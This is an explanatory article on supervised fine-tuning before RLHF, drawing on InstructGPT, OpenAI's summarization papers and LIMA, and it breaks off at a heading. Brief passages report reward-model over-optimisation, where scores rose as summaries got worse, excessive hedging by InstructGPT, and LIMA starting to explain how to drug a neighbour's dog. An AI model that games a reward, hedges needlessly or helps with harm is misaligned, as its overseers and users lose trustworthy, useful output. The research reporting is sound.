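# Supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations as the first stage of RLHF

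## How a model is trained on demonstrations before reward modeling and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. Developers apply it after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large body of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control. OpenAI developed its own version for language models between 2019 and 2022, ending with InstructGPT, a set of models it made from its pretrained model GPT-3.

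InstructGPT's training ran in three stages. First, people wrote responses to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. A prompt paired with its written response is called a demonstration, and training on demonstrations is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Next, people ranked several responses to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned from those rankings to score responses. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adjusted the fine-tuned model so that its responses scored higher.

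### Why a pretrained model does not simply answer

In the text that a pretrained model learns from, a question is often followed by something other than its answer. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter gives the example prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a pretrained model may continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, as a quiz sheet would. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, shows similar outputs from GPT-3. Given a definition of "serendipity" and asked to use the word in a sentence, GPT-3 produced three more definitions, each followed by the same request. Given a recipe for stuffed zucchini and asked for a shopping list, it supplied the next step of the recipe, the baking time.

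GPT-3 can often do a task if the prompt makes an answer the most likely continuation. Users did this by putting a few worked examples before their request. Two of the InstructGPT researchers each spent an hour competing to find the opening text that best got GPT-3 to follow instructions. SFT makes answering the default, so users no longer need to add this kind of text.

### The loss

Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the demonstrated response. The model, with parameters $\theta$, gives each token a probability based on the prompt and the response tokens before it. The SFT loss is the negative log probability of the whole response:

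$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Suppose a response has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Their joint probability is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1, and the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. The middle token accounts for 1.39 of that, the first for 0.69 and the last for 0.22, so raising the middle token's probability can reduce the loss the most. Training adjusts the parameters slightly to make all three tokens more probable, then repeats the process with other demonstrations. Many implementations report the average per token instead of the sum, as in Raschka's formula in a note on prompt masking, which gives this response a loss of about 0.77.

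This is the pretraining loss, except that the sum runs over only the response tokens. Developers usually mask the prompt tokens, which stay in the model's input but don't count toward the loss. Raschka points out that the model can still learn how the prompt bears on the answer, because its prediction of each response token depends on the prompt.

Researchers in reinforcement learning call this kind of training behavior cloning. The model is a policy, a rule that gives each possible response a probability, and it learns to copy recorded actions without any reward. During training, the model predicts each token from the demonstrator's earlier tokens. When generating a response, it has to predict from the tokens it has already written, including any mistakes, and the demonstrations may not show how to recover from those.

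### From books to Reddit summaries

OpenAI's early experiments used this stage inconsistently. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on two kinds of task. In the style tasks, the model read a short excerpt from a book and wrote 24 more tokens, and labelers picked the happiest or the most vividly descriptive of four continuations. Before the reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on BookCorpus, a large collection of books that nobody had selected for happy or vivid prose. This supervised training taught the model what sort of text to continue, and it learned the style later from the labelers' comparisons.

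For summarization, Ziegler and colleagues mostly skipped supervised training. They added "TL;DR:" ("too long; didn't read") after each article or Reddit post, which was enough to get a rough summary from the pretrained model, and started reinforcement learning from there. One variant began with SFT on human-written summaries instead. The policy that started from the pretrained model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles, compared with 6% and 30% for the policy that started with SFT, although labelers preferred the copying. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model already copied some of the time, and that training reinforced the copying because those summaries were accurate. Reinforcement learning works on responses that the policy already produces occasionally, so the results depend a good deal on the starting model.

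A year later, SFT had become the standard first step. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) started every reinforcement learning run from a model fine-tuned on Reddit summaries. They began with about 3 million posts and removed duplicates, posts from forums that a general reader would not understand, and posts whose summaries were shorter than 24 tokens or longer than 48. That left 123,169 posts, of which they held out about 5% for validation. They trained the models, which had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters in the main experiments, on the rest for one epoch.

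Reddit users wrote the demonstrations in this dataset as summaries of their own posts for other readers. The labelers OpenAI hired did not write demonstrations but judged summaries, mainly by comparing them in pairs. The researchers therefore controlled the quality of the demonstrations only by filtering. They hardly controlled the subject matter, and about two thirds of the posts were about relationships. Reinforcement learning could use a larger pool of 287,790 posts because that stage needs only prompts, not written summaries.

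### InstructGPT's labelers and what they wrote

InstructGPT had to handle whatever customers of OpenAI's programming interface might ask for: stories, lists of ideas, rewrites, answers to questions. No website held ready-made demonstrations for all that, so Ouyang and colleagues paid people to write them. They hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI, after a screening with four parts:

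- Candidates flagged sensitive text, and the researchers checked how often they agreed with the researchers' own labels.
- Candidates ranked model outputs by quality, with the same check.
- Candidates wrote responses to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
- Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech.

The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on the flagging and ranking and an average grade of 6 on the writing, but these were soft cutoffs and the final choice of labelers was subjective. Of the 19 labelers who later answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The labelers worked from written instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. The researchers told them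 to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but reversed this order for the final evaluations.

Labelers also had to invent most of the prompts. Customers seldom sent instructions to GPT-3, since it did not follow them well, and the project needed instructions to get going. Labelers wrote three kinds:

- **Plain prompts** set any task the labeler could think of, with an eye to variety.
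- **Few-shot prompts** consisted of one instruction, such as naming the sentiment of a tweet, with several pairs of queries and responses.
- **User-based prompts** followed uses that customers had described when they applied for access.

The final training set had 12,725 prompts, of which labelers wrote 11,295 and customers wrote 1,430. Labelers wrote all the responses. The researchers turned each few-shot instruction with $K$ pairs into $K$ training examples, each with one pair as the target and the other pairs as context. Many of the 11,295 labeler-written prompts therefore repeat an instruction with a different pair as the target, so the data is less varied than it would be with 11,295 separate instructions.

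The median contractor prompt was 324 tokens long and the median response only 18, or about a dozen words, as expected when a prompt contains many examples and the response is a label like "Positive". Customer prompts had a median of 67 tokens, and their responses 39. The demonstration for the zucchini recipe was a comma-separated list of nine ingredients. Based on the average lengths, all the demonstrations, including those held out for validation, total roughly 620,000 tokens.

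Labeler-written prompts were enough to train a first InstructGPT model by SFT alone. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) dates its deployment to January 2021. Because the model followed instructions, customers began to send it instructions, which OpenAI then used as training prompts, a step that the three-stage diagram leaves out. Customers supplied 1,430 of the prompts in the SFT data, 26,584 of the 33,207 training prompts for the reward model, and all 31,144 for reinforcement learning. The researchers used only prompts from the Playground, a web page for trying out models where a notice told customers about the reuse. They also removed personal information and took no more than about 200 prompts from any one customer.

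### Sixteen epochs and a misleading loss

Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 epochs, or passes through their data, whereas Stiennon and colleagues had trained for one. For the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, this meant about 25,000 updates on eight demonstrations each. People rated the model's responses higher with more epochs, even though the validation loss, the SFT loss on demonstrations that the model has not trained on, got worse after the first. Machine learning engineers normally stop training when this happens because they take it as a sign of overfitting, which means that the model is memorizing its training data.

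Part of the answer is probably that the loss measures how much probability the model gives to one person's exact words. Stiennon and colleagues had already observed that this treats an invented fact and a harmless choice between synonyms alike. In the earlier three-token response, further training might cut the probability of the middle token from 0.25 to 0.05 because the model now strongly favors a synonym. The joint probability would fall to 0.02 and the loss would rise from 2.30 to 3.91, but a reader would have no reason to like the model's own response less for using the synonym. Heavy training tends to make a model more confident in its own phrasing, which raises the loss whenever a held-out labeler phrased things differently. Ouyang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits both of their observations.

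They chose the final SFT models by the reward model's score on validation prompts, which predicted human preferences better than validation loss did. The reward model learned from comparisons, so comparison data helped select the "SFT model" in the paper's results, even though that model trained on demonstrations alone.

### What the later stages take from the SFT model

The most basic contribution of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is to produce responses that labelers can usefully compare. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, most of which came from SFT models. If the responses had come from GPT-3, labelers would often have been ranking irrelevant quiz questions. More generally, according to The RLHF Book, most RLHF pipelines cannot run without a model that has a basic ability to follow instructions.

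Each ranking is split into pairs, so a ranking of nine responses yields 36. The reward model assigns a score $r(x, y)$ to a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. It is trained so that $\sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, matches the probability that labelers prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding a constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. The researchers therefore shifted the scores to make the labelers' demonstrations average zero, which means that a response with a positive score scored higher than the average demonstration.

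SFT also provides starting weights. In Stiennon and colleagues' work, both the policy and the reward model began as copies of the SFT model. The InstructGPT paper describes the same arrangement in its main text, but according to its appendix, the final 6-billion-parameter reward model started, "mostly for historical reasons", from a GPT-3 model that the team had fine-tuned on public question-answering and reasoning datasets. Starting from GPT-3 or from an SFT model gave similar results. The policy still started from a model fine-tuned on demonstrations.

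The last contribution is a reference point. If PPO pursued the reward model's score alone, it would find responses that score well and read badly, because the reward model is reliable only for text like the text it trained on. Ziegler and colleagues ran their method without any restraint, using an automatic sentiment score as the reward, and got strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The remedy in all three papers is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The policy trains on a reduced reward:

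$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{RL}}$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the frozen SFT model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the running example, the SFT model assigns the response a probability of 0.1. If the policy in training assigns it 0.2, the ratio is 2, and with InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02 the penalty is 0.02 × ln 2, or about 0.014. This is very small compared with a one-point difference in reward, which raises the predicted probability that labelers prefer a response from 50% to 73%.

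The penalty is large when the policy strongly favors a response that the SFT model would almost never write. With a $\beta$ of 0.02, a response with probability $10^{-20}$ under the SFT model and close to 1 under the policy incurs a penalty of about 0.92, enough to cancel the advantage of a response that the reward model predicts labelers would choose 72% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues, who used a $\beta$ of 0.05, included the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single way of responding and to keep its responses close to those the reward model has seen. When Ouyang and colleagues tried a range of values, people rated the results poorly both with no penalty and with a $\beta$ of 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

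InstructGPT's PPO runs started from a separate SFT model rather than the 16-epoch one. This separate model was trained for two epochs on the same demonstrations with 10% pretraining data mixed in, and it also served as the reference for the KL penalty. The paper refers readers to Appendix E.11 for the reason, but the relevant experiment is in E.8. There the researchers compared one and two epochs, with 0%, 10% and 50% pretraining data, and found that only the 10% mix stood out in human ratings after PPO, though the results did not seem very sensitive to the choice. The "PPO" model in the paper's comparisons was therefore not trained from the "SFT" model it is compared with, although both started from GPT-3 and were trained on the same demonstrations.

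### What the stage costs

SFT took little compute compared with pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report that the 175-billion-parameter SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days to train, where one petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day. The PPO model of the same size took 60, in the version that also trained on pretraining text during reinforcement learning to limit drops in performance on standard benchmarks. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640. SFT thus used about 0.13% of the compute of pretraining, and PPO about 1.6%. These figures don't include the labelers' time.

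OpenAI said the whole procedure took less than 2% of the compute and data used for pretraining, and concluded from this that such training mainly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out by prompting. This is plausible because so little training limits how much new knowledge the model could have absorbed, though the model may still have absorbed some.

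## Supervised fine-tuning alone compared with RLHF

Reward modeling and reinforcement learning require a second kind of human data, and for InstructGPT they used about twelve times as much compute as SFT. In each of its three papers, OpenAI measured the benefit of these extra stages by asking labelers to compare the resulting model with one trained on demonstrations alone.

### OpenAI's comparisons

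The earliest comparison is the hardest to interpret because the winning policy mostly copied whole sentences. Ziegler and colleagues trained one policy by reinforcement learning alone, using 60,000 human judgments, and another by SFT on the full set of human-written summaries. For each of 1,024 texts, three labelers picked the better summary and the majority decided. The reinforcement learning policy beat the SFT policy on 97% of Reddit posts and 80% of news articles, and beat the human-written summaries on 96% and 84%. However, it lost narrowly to a baseline that copied the first three sentences of each text.

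Copying did keep the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries per dataset for claims that the source text did not support:

| Model | Accurate on Reddit | Accurate on news |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| SFT alone | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The models that started with SFT paraphrased more and often did it badly, for example by swapping people's names, so labelers had a good reason to prefer copied sentences. They may also have preferred them because copying is quick to check, which is a bad reason. When choosing among four summaries of Reddit posts, labelers agreed with the researchers only 46% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time. The 97% shows that reinforcement learning fitted the labelers'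 choices, but it is weak evidence that the summaries were better.

Stiennon and colleagues supervised their labelers much more closely, and the labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of paired comparisons. Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of an SFT model ten times as large to the Reddit users' 43% of the time. At 6.7 billion parameters, labelers gave the top score of 7 for overall quality to 45% of the feedback-trained model's summaries, 20% of the SFT model's and 23% of the Reddit users'. The feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries, and length explained about a third of the gap between feedback training and SFT at this size. After an adjustment for length, labelers still preferred the feedback-trained model's summaries to the Reddit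 users' about 65% of the time.

A model that imitated the Reddit users perfectly would win about half of its comparisons with them, so 43% is already close to the target for imitation. Reinforcement learning does not train the model to imitate them, so it can pass 50%.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues compared every model with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, using prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. GPT-3 did worst, followed by GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt, then the SFT models, then the models trained with PPO. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to the SFT model's in 73.4% of comparisons, about the rate that a one-point difference in reward model score would predict. Labelers who had produced no training data had similar preferences. The SFT model was a fairly strong baseline by the standards of the time. Labelers preferred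 versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on about a million examples from FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks, to the SFT model in 29.8% and 26.8% of comparisons, respectively.

On some measures, SFT accounted for most of the improvement over GPT-3. In figures OpenAI published with the paper, which combine results across model sizes, labelers found 81.1% of GPT-3's responses appropriate for a customer assistant, compared with 88.0% of the SFT models' and 90.2% of InstructGPT's. Reinforcement learning lowered the score on SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test scored from 0 to 100. Without examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 scored 64.3, SFT 57.7 and PPO 43.7. Training on pretraining text during PPO raised the score to 59.9.

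### Unequal budgets

These results show that adding comparisons and reinforcement learning to an SFT model improves it, but not that labelers' time is better spent on comparisons than on demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this about their own study, in which labelers spent thousands of hours on 64,832 comparisons, while the SFT model learned from summaries that Reddit users had written for free. For a fair test, they would have needed to spend a similar amount of labeler time on high-quality demonstrations, which they called "prohibitively expensive". The InstructGPT results have the same problem, since the PPO model benefited from the labelers' rankings as well as their demonstrations.

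Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 demonstrations, and human judges preferred its responses to those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 44% of the time. PPO with human comparisons raised this to 55%. SFT on all 52,000 demonstrations in their dataset did not produce a similar gain. However, text-davinci-003 had written the demonstrations, so a model trained to imitate them could be expected to win about half the time at best. The experiment shows that adding demonstrations of the same quality can stop helping, but not how much the model would have improved if the same money had been spent on better ones. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both methods, wrote that a systematic comparison of the two stages was still missing.

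### New kinds of prompts and less varied responses

Stiennon and colleagues also tested their Reddit-trained models on news articles. Labelers gave the 6.7-billion-parameter SFT model an average of 4.41 out of 7, slightly below the 4.60 for the pretrained model with examples in its prompt. The feedback-trained model scored 5.25, close to the 5.40 for a model fine-tuned on news summaries, even though its summaries were a little over half as long. The SFT model seems to have learned habits specific to Reddit, while the reward model learned something about summaries in general.

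Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared models trained with SFT and with RLHF on summarization and instruction following. They tested the models on prompts similar to the training prompts and on different ones. RLHF generalized better than SFT, especially when the new prompts differed more from the training prompts. It also made responses much less varied, particularly among several responses to the same prompt.

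The objective itself explains much of this loss of variety. Ziegler and colleagues give the policy that would maximize the reward after the KL penalty. With an SFT model as the reference, it is

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If the SFT model finds two responses equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the reward model predicts that labelers would prefer the higher-reward one only 52.5% of the time. But with InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, the optimal policy would produce it $e^5$, or about 148, times as often as the other. PPO stops well before reaching this optimum, but it moves in that direction. SFT instead spreads probability over the responses that different demonstrators wrote, which helps someone who wants ten different story ideas but is a drawback when some of the demonstrations are bad.

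### What the likelihood loss rewards

The SFT loss has no term for how bad a mistake is. Jiang and colleagues make this precise by rewriting SFT as reinforcement learning. In their version, the model samples a response $y$ and receives an implied reward of

$$r_{\text{SFT}}(x,y) = \frac{\mathbb{1}\{y = y_{\text{demo}}\}}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)},$$

which is zero unless the response matches the demonstration word for word. A good paraphrase and a dangerous falsehood both earn zero. When the response does match, the reward is larger the less likely the model was to write it. A demonstration with probability 0.1 earns 10, and one with probability 0.02 earns 50, so the most surprising demonstrations pull hardest on the model. One of the methods in the survey, DFT, multiplies each token's loss by the model's own probability for that token to offset this effect.

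Stiennon and colleagues found that likelihood tracks quality poorly. In pairs of summaries from their 6.7-billion-parameter SFT model, the summary to which the model assigned higher probability was the one labelers preferred 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The reward model matched the labelers' preference 70% of the time. Length is part of the problem. Each extra token lowers a summary's total probability, so the more probable summary was usually the shorter one, and labelers tended to prefer longer ones.

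SFT also trains the model to copy the demonstrators' mistakes. One InstructGPT prompt contains a news passage in which jobless claims rose to 870,000 from 866,000, and a request for one good and one bad sign for the job market. The labeler wrote in the demonstration that claims rose from 860,000. Training on this demonstration makes the model more likely to misreport a number given in the prompt. Comparisons are noisy too, but a reward model can learn from many of them that labelers dislike wrong numbers, and can then penalize wrong numbers in responses that nobody has compared.

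### Errors that compound

A model trained by SFT never practices continuing from its own mistakes. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can cost. Suppose that a task has $T$ steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the imitator errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step when it is in situations the expert would reach. In the worst case, every step after its first error goes wrong. With $J$ for the expected total cost, $\hat\pi$ for the imitator and $\pi^*$ for the expert, this gives

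$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the bound allows an extra cost of up to 10. If the imitator recovered after each error, the extra cost would be about $T\epsilon$, or 0.1.

DAgger, an algorithm from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), deals with this by training the imitator on situations it reaches itself. The imitator acts, the expert labels what it should have done in those situations, and the imitator retrains on the enlarged dataset. When the expert can recover from mistakes with little loss, the imitator's extra loss grows in proportion to $T$. Like DAgger, reinforcement learning trains on the policy's own responses, but the reward model only scores them and doesn't supply a correction.

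The quadratic bound is probably too pessimistic for language models. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out that it comes partly from measuring errors one step at a time. The SFT loss covers the whole response, so reducing it brings the model's distribution over whole responses closer to the demonstrator's. If a response earns a total reward between 0 and $R$, the model's expected reward can fall short of the demonstrator's by at most $R$ times the total variation distance between the two distributions. This bound does not depend separately on the length of the response. In the earlier example, the chance of any error is at most $T\epsilon$, or 10%, so if a reader scores the whole response once on a scale from 0 to 1, the expected score falls by at most 0.1.

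Foster and colleagues prove that reaching a given quality need not take more demonstrations as responses get longer, provided that the total reward stays in a fixed range and the policies considered don't become more complex with length. The guarantee is strongest when the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. InstructGPT's 40 or so labelers didn't, and no model reproduces them exactly. Still, the result weakens the claim that imitation must fail on long responses. Compounding errors are a real risk, but they can't by themselves explain why RLHF did better in the comparisons above, many of which involved quite short responses.

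### Judging an answer and writing one

A better explanation may be that people can recognize a good answer more easily than they can write one. Most people who couldn't write a good poem can still tell which of two poems they prefer. Stiennon and colleagues expected reward modeling to be more useful than demonstrations where good demonstrations take great skill or a lot of time. A trained reward model can also improve responses without reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled many summaries from the SFT model and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. When average scores were equal, labelers found these summaries about as good as the PPO policy's. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the reward model, and PPO is one way of using it.

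A reward model contains no information beyond the comparisons it learned from, so it isn't obvious why training against one should help. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) suggest that a rule for judging responses is often simpler than a rule for producing them, so a model can learn to judge from less data. Reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that do well under some simple rule. When they cut the task to writing two-word summaries, which are about as easy to write as to judge, the advantage of training on the model's own samples disappeared. They compared reinforcement learning with direct training on the same preferences, not with SFT, but the explanation also applies to demonstrations.

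The argument for RLHF over supervised fine-tuning alone depends on people judging what matters. Ziegler and colleagues' labelers seem to have rewarded copying partly because it was easy to check. When Stiennon and colleagues optimized too hard against an early reward model, its scores kept rising while labelers liked the summaries less and less. Judging a long technical answer may take nearly as much expertise as writing one.

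### Facts the model does not know

OpenAI co-founder John Schulman made a different case against relying on SFT, concerning hallucination, in which a model makes up facts. He gave it in an April 2023 lecture, which Berkeley News published as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. The Decoder reports that he described one type of hallucination as pattern completion, where the model fails to express its uncertainty.

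Suppose a labeler is asked who wrote an obscure novel and gives the right name. If the model learned the name in pretraining, the demonstration trains it to give answers it has learned. If it didn't, the model can reduce its loss only by giving a name it has no basis for, and it may learn to do the same with other questions. If the labeler instead writes "I don't know", a model that did learn the name may be trained not to give it. Labelers can't see what the model learned in pretraining, so they can't reliably avoid both problems.

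A reward can solve this because it applies to the model's own answers. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores $-c$, and admitting ignorance scores 0. A model that is right with probability $p$ has an expected reward of $p - c(1-p)$ for answering, so it should answer only if $p$ is above $c/(1+c)$. With $c = 3$, the threshold is 75%. With $c = 0$, guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most benchmarks score models this way. Reinforcement learning therefore helps only if the reward penalizes confident errors, which requires someone or something to detect them.

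Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the first half of the argument. They prompted a pretrained model repeatedly to find out which facts it already knew, then fine-tuned it on question sets with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones, and as it learned them, it got worse at answering other questions from its existing knowledge. Stopping training early prevented most of the damage because the model had fitted few of the unknown facts by then. This supports Schulman's mechanism, though the researchers measured wrong answers rather than how often the model answered "I don't know". It also raises the question of whether InstructGPT's 16 epochs caused similar damage, since they gave the model plenty of time to fit facts it didn't know.

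Lin, Gao and colleagues, in *FLAME*, found that training on more factual responses does not necessarily make a model more factual. They instead had the pretrained model write its own demonstrations for questions about facts, so that SFT would not introduce facts it didn't know. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, showed that models fine-tuned on demonstrations that answered unfamiliar questions with "I don't know" gave the same answer to other unfamiliar questions. The problem therefore lies in demonstrations written without regard to what the model knows, rather than in imitation itself.

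In the InstructGPT experiments, the SFT models hallucinated less than the models trained with PPO. OpenAI's published hallucination rates, combined across model sizes, are 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for SFT and 17.2% for InstructGPT (the paper's text gives 21% for InstructGPT). Schulman's argument doesn't apply to these results, because Ouyang and colleagues measured hallucination on tasks such as summarization, where a response should contain only information from the prompt and the model doesn't need to know the facts already. The SFT models may also have had fewer chances to invent things if they wrote shorter responses. Ouyang and colleagues suggest very short responses as a possible reason for the SFT models' low toxicity, but did not test this explanation for hallucination.

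TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions from models, is closer to the case Schulman had in mind. The table shows the results for the 175-billion-parameter models, as judged by other models trained for the purpose. "Informative" excludes answers such as "I have no comment".

| | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 28.4% | 51.5% | 75.5% | 71.2% |
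| True and informative | 25.1% | 27.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |
| True, when told to decline if unsure | 43.8% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 61.0% |
| True and informative, when told to decline if unsure | 24.2% | 20.6% | 58.8% | 31.5% |

With ordinary prompts, SFT made answers more truthful mainly by making them less informative, while PPO gave far more answers that were both true and informative. When instructed to decline if unsure, the SFT model followed the instruction well, perhaps too well, and gave false answers only 15% of the time. The PPO model gave false answers 6% of the time, but the version also trained on pretraining text, which OpenAI called InstructGPT, did so 39% of the time. Reinforcement learning improved truthfulness in most of these comparisons, but it did not reliably teach the model to decline when unsure.

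Rewarding caution can also make a model hedge too much. When prompted with a question about what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT output a list of the factors involved and a statement that the result could not be predicted accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they told labelers to reward humility about uncertain claims, and the reward model learned that preference.

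## How many demonstrations are needed and who writes them

InstructGPT's labelers wrote responses for about 13,000 prompts. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues got competitive results with 1,000. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's pretrained model, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

### LIMA's thousand examples

Most of the examples already existed on the web:

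| Source | Examples | Average response, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other topics | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow articles | 200 | 1,811 |
| Stories from a Reddit writing forum | 150 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions, an existing dataset | 50 | 92 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 |

The researchers took top Stack Exchange answers with a score of at least 10. They dropped answers that were very short or long, used the first person, or referred to other answers. They picked the Reddit stories by hand. They kept a uniform tone in the 200 responses they wrote themselves, often acknowledging the question before answering it.

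LIMA used far fewer prompts than InstructGPT but about as much demonstration text, because its thousand examples are long. Based on the averages in the table, LIMA's responses total about 685,000 tokens, more than half of them from wikiHow. The responses InstructGPT's labelers wrote total roughly 620,000 tokens.

The researchers trained the model for 15 epochs and chose a version from between the fifth and tenth by reading responses to 50 held-out prompts. As with InstructGPT, the loss on held-out text rose while the responses improved.

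Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses with those of other models on 300 prompts. They could also answer that neither response was significantly better, and the paper's headline figures count these ties in LIMA's favor:

| Compared with | LIMA better or tied | Other model better |
|---|---|---|
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI, trained with RLHF) | 65% | 35% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% | 42% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% | 54% |
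| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 43% | 57% |

When GPT-4 was the judge, it preferred LIMA's response to its own 19% of the time, which suggests that ties make up more than half of the 43%. The result against DaVinci003 can't show that SFT on good data beats RLHF, because the two models also differ in their pretraining. A fairer comparison is with a version of LLaMA 65B that the researchers fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-written examples. Crowd workers tended to prefer LIMA, which was fine-tuned on 52 times fewer examples.

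### Diversity, quality and quantity

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different sets of 2,000 examples and had ChatGPT grade its responses for helpfulness from 1 to 6. The model scored higher when trained on filtered Stack Exchange answers than on wikiHow articles. The researchers attribute this to Stack Exchange's more diverse prompts, since wikiHow's are all "how to" questions. Training on filtered rather than unfiltered Stack Exchange answers raised the score by half a point, but using up to 16 times as many filtered examples made no clear difference.

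The quantity result should be treated with some caution because the grading instructions reserved the top score for responses that use headings, bullet points or numbered lists. A model can learn this formatting from few examples. If more data had made the model better at mathematics, this test would probably not have shown it.

Adding a few demonstrations of the right kind had a large effect. LIMA was first trained without any dialogues, and it failed on 15 of 42 turns in 10 test chats. After the researchers added 30 dialogues and trained again from the pretrained model, it failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent turns rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. The test was small and the researchers graded it themselves, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

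LIMA's safety results were less convincing. Its training set had 13 examples of declining a harmful request, and the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It was more likely to respond unsafely when that intent was implicit. When asked how to drug a neighbor's barking dog without leaving signs, it recommended a medicine and began to explain the dosage.

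Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, later tested models on harmful questions. Fine-tuning on LIMA raised the average harm score of the pretrained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 3.84 to 4.63, whereas Meta's own chat version scored 1.00. The LIMA version had apparently learned to be helpful without learning when to refuse.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

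Zhou and colleagues explained their results with the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A subdistribution of formats is one kind of text that the model can already produce, such as a helpful answer rather than a quiz sheet.

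Researchers have defended the superficial alignment hypothesis with three claims: a few examples are enough, changing a few parameters is enough, and a prompt alone is enough. Each claim can be true or false independently of the others. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) distinguished them in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* because people on both sides had been arguing about different things.

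#### Prompting alone

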